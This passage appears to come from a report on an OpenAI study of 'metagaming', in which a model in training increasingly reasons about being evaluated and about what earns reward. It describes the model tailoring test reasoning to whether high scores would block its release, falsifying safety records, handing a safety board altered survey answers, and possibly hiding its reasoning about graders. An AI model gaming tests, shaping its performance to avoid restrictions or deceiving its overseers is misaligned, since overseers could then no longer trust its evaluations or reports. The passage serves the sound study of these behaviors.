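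Metagaming became more common during training, in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that its alignment might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

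This has the form of strategic thinking, since the model weighs several possibilities about what earns reward before it acts. It also became selective. In one test, its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when OpenAI told it that scoring above a certain level would prevent its release, but not when scoring below that level would.

But this reasoning often came without any improvement in the model's behavior. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before. In one, which tempted the model to give a safety board an altered copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated during training with no significant net change. Researchers who count planning phrases could easily mistake a thought about hidden tests for progress in planning, since a model might introduce it with "but wait" or "let me verify". The case shows that more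 deliberate reasoning late in training can be about passing the test instead of solving the problem. However, the training may have used rewards other than correct final answers, so it's unclear whether a pure outcome reward would produce the same result.

OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over the same period, so the model wasn't usually turning these thoughts into exploits. Later training, which included work on alignment, reduced metagaming in the test with the safety records from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the safety-records test had stopped reasoning about the grader or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.
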